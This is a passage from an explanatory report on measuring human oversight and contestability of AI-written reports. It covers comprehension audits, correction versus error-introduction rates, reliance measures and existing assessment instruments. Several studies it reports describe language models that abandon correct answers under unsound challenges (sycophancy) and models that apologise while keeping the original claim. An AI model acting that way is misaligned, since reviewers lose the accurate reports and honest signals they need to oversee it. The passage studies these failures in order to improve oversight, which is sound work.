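One concern is that people may keep approving work while paying it less attention. In open-source AI projects, about 80% of code changes with no trace of AI use received a formal human review, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI use. This is weak evidence of inattention, since some code needs less comment, but a count of approvals would not show this drop.

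A comprehension audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal work choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
2. They study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. At the meeting, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person must understand each important aspect, but nobody has to explain a model's internals better than the field as a whole can.
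4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and support their claims about the team's understanding with evidence from the meeting and the documents.
5. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would have to rely more on warning signs.

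The team can contest the result, first by asking for corrections to a draft of the report. They or their managers can then appeal to an audit review board, which may be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board examines the notes or recording of the meeting and usually hears both sides. It can order a new audit by different people, but Bodkin and colleagues want the board to rely mainly on the original meeting, because a second one would give the team more time to study.

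Restrictions stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise, any team could release its work just by appealing. But a team with a sound objection also stays blocked until the board rules, so a slow board could make the right to appeal nearly worthless. The evidence is also difficult for the board to judge, because the auditors are supposed to grade what people understood when they approved the work, while the recording shows what those people could explain some time later.

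An organisation could apply the same idea to AI-written reports by occasionally asking reviewers to explain a report they had signed. A reviewer who approved the finding against the supplier should be able to say why a shared certificate number matters and what else could explain it. Just expecting such questions might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect from telling people they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well.

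### Checking and judging

Nearly all these experiments used questions with a known answer. Frederickson (2026), in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, argues that such questions cover only one of the two things human reviewers do. *Verification* is checking whether an output matches a target already set, such as whether an AI system copied a figure correctly from a study. *Judgement* is choosing the target, or deciding which kind of error is worse. For example, when a study only just fits the criteria for a medical review, whether to include it depends on whether missing a relevant study would be worse than including an irrelevant one.

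Reviewers of the supplier report have to do both, and they run into different limits:

| | Verification: do the two certificates share a number? | Judgement: is a shared number enough to suspend the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Reading the certificates correctly | Knowing what an untested batch or a false accusation would cost |
| Time | Grows with the number of documents | Goes mostly into settling the rule, which can then serve many cases |
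| Authority | Access to the originals and permission to correct the finding | A mandate to decide whose losses the company puts first |

Time is usually the first obstacle to verification. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI system that graded tests began by regrading every test themselves, but soon realised that they could not finish. They then looked for the cases that mattered most, such as tests with no points or full points, and tests that a student would fail if the AI system gave too few points. Choosing that last group involved a judgement that wrongly failing a student is worse than wrongly passing one.

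More time or expertise cannot settle a judgement if nobody has decided what the organisation wants. The practitioners who disagreed about whether to start with severe failures or policy failures had the same data, and each order could be right for a different team. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this unless someone makes the decision rule and the trade-off explicit. Without a stated rule, one reviewer may suspend the supplier and another may clear it on the same evidence, without either making a factual mistake.

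A reviewer who signs a report should therefore state which of the two jobs they did. Someone else can check a claim such as "I compared both certificates with the laboratory's records." "A shared number is enough to suspend a supplier" is a policy, and the supplier needs to know who at the company can change it.

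## Measuring contestability

Suppose two AI systems each report that a supplier missed a test, and both are wrong because a clerk mistyped a certificate number, giving two certificates the same number. One report says only that "the certification records suggest incomplete testing". The other shows both certificates, states the assumption that a repeated number means a missed test, and lets the reviewer reject that assumption. A reviewer could correct the second report in ten minutes but would hardly know where to start with the first. An accuracy score counts both verdicts as wrong. If each system is right about 90 suppliers in 100, their scores are identical, so accuracy gives a company no basis for choosing between them.

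### What review corrects and what it spoils

The difference appears only when someone compares the verdicts before and after review. The correction rate, C, is the share of wrong verdicts that review puts right. The error-introduction rate, K, is the share of right verdicts that review makes wrong. If a share e of the verdicts is wrong at the start, review changes accuracy by

eC − (1 − e)K.

With C = 60% and K = 5%, this gives:

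| Wrong before review | Corrected per 100 reports | Made wrong per 100 reports | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 points |
| 5% | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 points |
| 1% | 0.6 | 4.95 | −4.35 points |

Review breaks even when e = K/(C + K), which here is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%.

Suppose these rates apply to the itemised reports, while reviewers of the vague reports have the same K but correct only 10% of wrong verdicts. If both systems start at 90% accuracy, review raises the accuracy of the itemised reports to 91.5% and lowers that of the vague ones to 86.5%.

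The rates in this example are invented, not taken from a published benchmark, but they show why review gets harder to justify as AI systems improve. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn less than about 0.6% of the correct verdicts. The formula treats all errors alike. At e = 5%, review would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected mattered twice as much as each error it introduced.

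Measuring C and K requires knowing which verdicts were right. Park and colleagues' study of student auditors, for example, gives neither rate because nobody checked the labels independently. Wrong reports may also be too scarce to estimate C precisely. Among 200 reports with a 5% error rate, about ten are wrong, and if reviewers correct six of them, the 95% confidence interval for C runs from 26% to 88%.

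An organisation can avoid this problem by planting errors, as PROVE did in clinical-trial tables. It then has to combine the measured rates with its real error rate. The reviewers in the example would raise accuracy by 27.5 points in a test where half the reports are wrong, but that figure doesn't measure their value at work. They would probably check more carefully than usual once they noticed how many reports were wrong, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a system's own.

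### Measures of appropriate reliance

Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the similar problem of how people use AI advice. One common measure is the *switch fraction*, or how often people change their answer to match the advice. Another is the *weight of advice*, or how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on advice, and that appropriate reliance is harder to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

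In experiments on this, a person usually answers a question, sees the AI system's answer, and may then change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person started out wrong and the AI system was right. It is the share in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person started out right and the AI system was wrong. It is the share in which the person did not switch.

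These rates correspond roughly to 1 − K and C. But a reviewer normally has no answer before reading the report, and neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI system both start out wrong. C, by contrast, includes cases where a reviewer first agrees with a wrong report and then corrects it after opening the certificates.

Combining the rates for right and wrong reports into one number can hide a bad reviewer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of relying on right advice by the rate of relying on wrong advice. The reviewers in the example, who accept 95% of right reports and 40% of wrong ones, would have a ratio of about 2.4. Someone who accepted 47.5% of right reports and 20% of wrong ones would have the same ratio. If 10% of reports were wrong, that person would correct eight wrong verdicts in every hundred reports but overturn about 47 right ones.

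Accuracy is just as uninformative about AI checkers, since one that approves everything is as accurate as the system it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) therefore uses *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the system's accuracy without a checker. A checker that approves everything has a gain of zero. Across the models tested, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of a different model family. The measure assumes that the system keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one, so a checker can score well by filtering answers accurately, even if it can't explain what was wrong with those it rejected.

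### Crossing reports with objections

C and K describe the reviewer and the system together. In many systems the reviewer objects and a language model, or a colleague, decides whether to change the report, so that decision needs a test of its own. The test should combine right and wrong verdicts with sound and unsound objections:

| | Sound objection | Unsound objection |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict is wrong:** the supplier tested every batch | "The laboratory has a separate record for each batch." The system should change the verdict. | "This supplier has never let us down." The system should reject this reason and may look for better evidence. |
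| **The verdict is right:** one batch went untested | "The report gives the wrong page for the second certificate." The system should correct the page and keep the verdict. | "The repeated number must be a typing mistake," although the laboratory never received the batch. The system should keep the verdict and explain why. |

A good system accepts sound objections and rejects unsound ones. Testers should publish the rates for both, because a system can score 100% on the first by accepting every objection, or on the second by rejecting every objection. Testers can easily leave out objections to small errors, such as a wrong page number, but these show whether the system can correct a detail without overturning its conclusion. If the system drops a wrong verdict in response to an unsound objection, the tester should count that as a failure to reject the objection, even though the new verdict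 is right.

Objections should also come in opposed pairs, such as "the supplier is careful" and "the supplier is careless". Testing only one side can't distinguish sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) from a stable preference. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates this with matters of taste. A model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. On other topics, such as cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

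In an argument graph, the formula applies sound and mistaken edits alike, so this test has to cover whoever approves the edits.

### Models that give up right answers

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) come closest to this crossed test in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They asked two small open models 327 questions and had 17 challengers, mostly other AI models, respond to each answer. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time, respectively. Testing only whether Gemma accepted valid corrections would have missed that it usually abandoned right answers when wrongly challenged.

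Training the models to answer more accurately made little difference to how often they gave up right answers. Abbasloo and Cheng then trained them to argue against their own answers, judge the argument, and answer again. The training penalised giving up a right answer and refusing a valid challenge equally, since penalising only the first could have produced models that never change their answers. When challenged by 11 leading models, the retrained models gave up right answers less often than those trained in the usual ways, by an average of 25 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the rates themselves may not carry over to a modern report-writing system.

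A model's response to an objection depends on the objection's form as well as its content. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested models on pairs of conflicting answers to exam questions. Models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they had to compare both answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept an objection that included detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques. A company could therefore send the disputed finding and the objection to a fresh copy of the model as two unlabelled alternatives, instead of letting the reviewer argue with the copy that wrote the report.

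Models vary widely in how often they abandon a claim when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated challenges such as "That's baseless." GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The study did not record whether the original claims were right, so GPT-5.2's low rate could come from keeping correct claims or from failing to withdraw wrong ones.

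Their data also show that an apology is a poor sign of a correction. Models apologised in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they kept the original claim. At that rate, if a company's log counted every "I apologise for the error" as an accepted objection, more than half of those entries would be false. The log should instead record whether the finding changed after the objection.

Even an objection without a reason can do some good. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, and analysed the results with the same arithmetic as the formula for C and K. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy. When it could reply at length, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a gain of

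0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 points.

When Lee cut the model's replies off after 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model corrected only 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is not statistically significant. A test that allows only short replies would therefore miss most of the benefit.

At the rates for long replies, a system that was right 90% of the time would lose about eight points. The rates can differ, though. On Lee's easier questions, the model started at 85.9%, abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and gained 3.9 points. So a company has to measure both rates on its own reports.

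Lee also tried to stop the model from giving way by altering its internal activity. In a version of the test without written reasoning, this reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. A developer who measured only resistance to pressure would have missed the drop in corrections.

### Further measures and what they miss

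Other measures help to explain why C is low or K is high, but each has a gap:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error localisation | Share of objections that mark the part that is wrong | Omissions, which have no sentence to mark |
| Grounding | Share of findings that the cited evidence supports | Contrary evidence that the report leaves out |
| Calibration | Match between stated confidence and how often the system is right | A system that gives every finding 90% and is right 90% of the time, which tells a reviewer nothing about where to look |
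| Reviewer time | Minutes of review per wrong verdict corrected | Right verdicts that hurried reviewers make wrong |
| Repeatability | Share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict | A mistake that recurs in every run |
| Completeness of the record | Share of changes logged with the old text, the reason and the person responsible | Objections that nobody made |

One test of grounding puts another case's evidence in the file. This shows whether a system notices irrelevant material, but not whether it leaves out relevant material. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, offer a way to test for such omissions. They build one argument graph from a debate and another from its summary, then compare the share of arguments on each side. They also check whether each proposal's strength stays on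 the same side of 0.5 or, more strictly, within a chosen margin, such as 0.1.

In the original supplier graph, the test log and the shared certificate number together give the claim a strength of 0.60. If a report includes only the log, its content is all well grounded, but the claim's strength is 0.90. Both values are above 0.5, so only the stricter measure and the share of arguments reveal the omission. But these measures depend on extracting the graphs correctly. The model that Cunningham's team used to build them classified 68% of test pairs correctly as support, attack or neither, and their human coders agreed on only 77%.

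Checking even one requirement can take a reviewer a long time. Peng, Qi and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours labelling 2,458 items for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Each label recorded whether a long AI output met a single requirement. This took about 12 minutes an item, including a second independent label and time to settle disagreements, so a manager with ten minutes for a whole report will not check it this thoroughly.

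A repeatability test should rerun the same case and also vary the workload. Peng and colleagues found that when AI judges had to check records of coding work against four or five requirements at once, their accuracy fell, often by more than ten points. A majority vote over three to five runs removed most of the random variation.

**Completeness of the record.** Moreira and colleagues award up to ten points for how detailed the logs are, who can read them, how long the organisation keeps them, whether it tells people what it logs, and how well it tracks errors. A system can earn all ten even if no one has ever objected. An auditor could learn more by picking changed verdicts at random and trying to reconstruct each change from the log.

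### Four existing instruments

Several published instruments assess AI systems or the checks on them. Only one of the four described here, Moreira and colleagues' Contestability Assessment Scale, was designed for contestability. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discovery Certification Protocol, and *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) presents Verification Autonomy Levels. RuVerBench is a set of 2,458 items that Peng and colleagues labelled.

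| Instrument | What it tests | Main results | Did a person contest a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability Assessment Scale | Features that should help people challenge a system | 0.551 for a radiology system, 0.44 for loans, 0.32 for news recommendations | No |
| Discovery Certification Protocol | Whether an AI agent's result is useful, and whether fresh agents can match it without its experimental data | No matches in 96 attempts on each of two real datasets | No, AI agents made the attempts |
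| Verification Autonomy Levels | Where a check gets its standard, and what passing it guarantees | Agreement of 0.77 to 0.84 between AI raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | No |
| RuVerBench | Whether AI judges can tell if an output meets a requirement | Best scores of 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding work (guessing gives 50) | No, people only labelled the items |

The Contestability Assessment Scale is a weighted questionnaire. Explainability counts for 0.30 of the total. Openness to contestation, traceability and safeguards count for 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing for 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations for 0.07 each. A system that let nobody contest its decisions, offered no help with contesting them and never corrected a decision would lose 0.12, 0.07 and 0.10 respectively. It could still score 0.71, well above all three systems that Moreira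 and colleagues assessed.

Moreira and colleagues scored those three systems themselves as illustrations, and two of the totals appear to be wrong. The loan system's points add up to 0.51, not the stated 0.44, and the news system's add up to 0.38, not 0.32. The questionnaire is more useful as a checklist than as a score, since it includes practical questions that are easy to forget, such as whether there is a deadline for answering an appeal and whether people can see how often earlier challenges succeeded.

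The Discovery Certification Protocol defines a successful challenge in advance, and audit reports could do the same. After a hidden test confirms that the agent's result is useful, fresh agents receive the same starting information and web pages but none of the first agent's experimental results. If any of them reaches the required score by any valid method, this refutes the claim that the result couldn't have been reached without the experiments. Anyone can recompute the decision from the saved records, but this can't show that the records are genuine.

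When none of n independent attempts succeeds, Ning and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the success rate. For 96 attempts and 99% confidence, it is

1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%.

A company could use the same formula for unsound objections. If its system rejected all 96 in a random sample of the kind it will meet, the company could be 99% confident that fewer than 4.7% of such objections would succeed. Showing that the rate was below 0.6% would require a sample of more than 750, all rejected.

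The experiments are less persuasive. On both real datasets, the result was a table of 16 values, and the evaluator filled in eight that the original agent had chosen to measure. The fresh agents had to predict those eight, so it is not surprising that they failed. When new agents could take measurements, they matched the original result in only 9 of 30 runs on one dataset and 16 of 30 on the other. Ning and colleagues ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate.

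Yin's levels run from 0, where the only assurance comes from the model that did the work, to 5, a check that is complete for every property, which Yin argues is impossible. A level 2 check compares answers with an independent standard and can show that they are correct, but not that none is missing. Yin's system once gave 2 as the solution to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and the check passed because substituting 2 back into the problem worked. Similarly, matching every entry in the supplier's log to a certificate shows that the entries are genuine, but can't reveal a batch that the log leaves out. The reviewer therefore needs to object to the scope of the check and ask for the delivery records.

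The levels describe what a check can guarantee, not how well it works. On 20 mathematics problems, a language model working alone solved all 20 in each of three runs, while Yin's system of solving and checking in steps solved 16, 15 and 13. The extra steps could only lower the score, since the model alone had left no errors to correct. It is also uncertain whether people would assign the levels consistently, since Yin has not yet tested human raters. AI raters agreed well with each other, but their agreement with Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55.

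RuVerBench has the best human data of the four. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, then settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Against the final labels, people averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding work, about the same as the best AI judges. Three of the strongest AI judges made largely different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding work. This is more encouraging than most results on shared errors.

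Nobody challenged the judges' verdicts in RuVerBench. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and people would be most likely to dispute those. RuVerBench already has labels, so it would be fairly easy to turn it into a crossed test. Researchers could take correct and incorrect verdicts from the judges, have people write one sound and one unsound objection to each, and record which objections changed the verdict.
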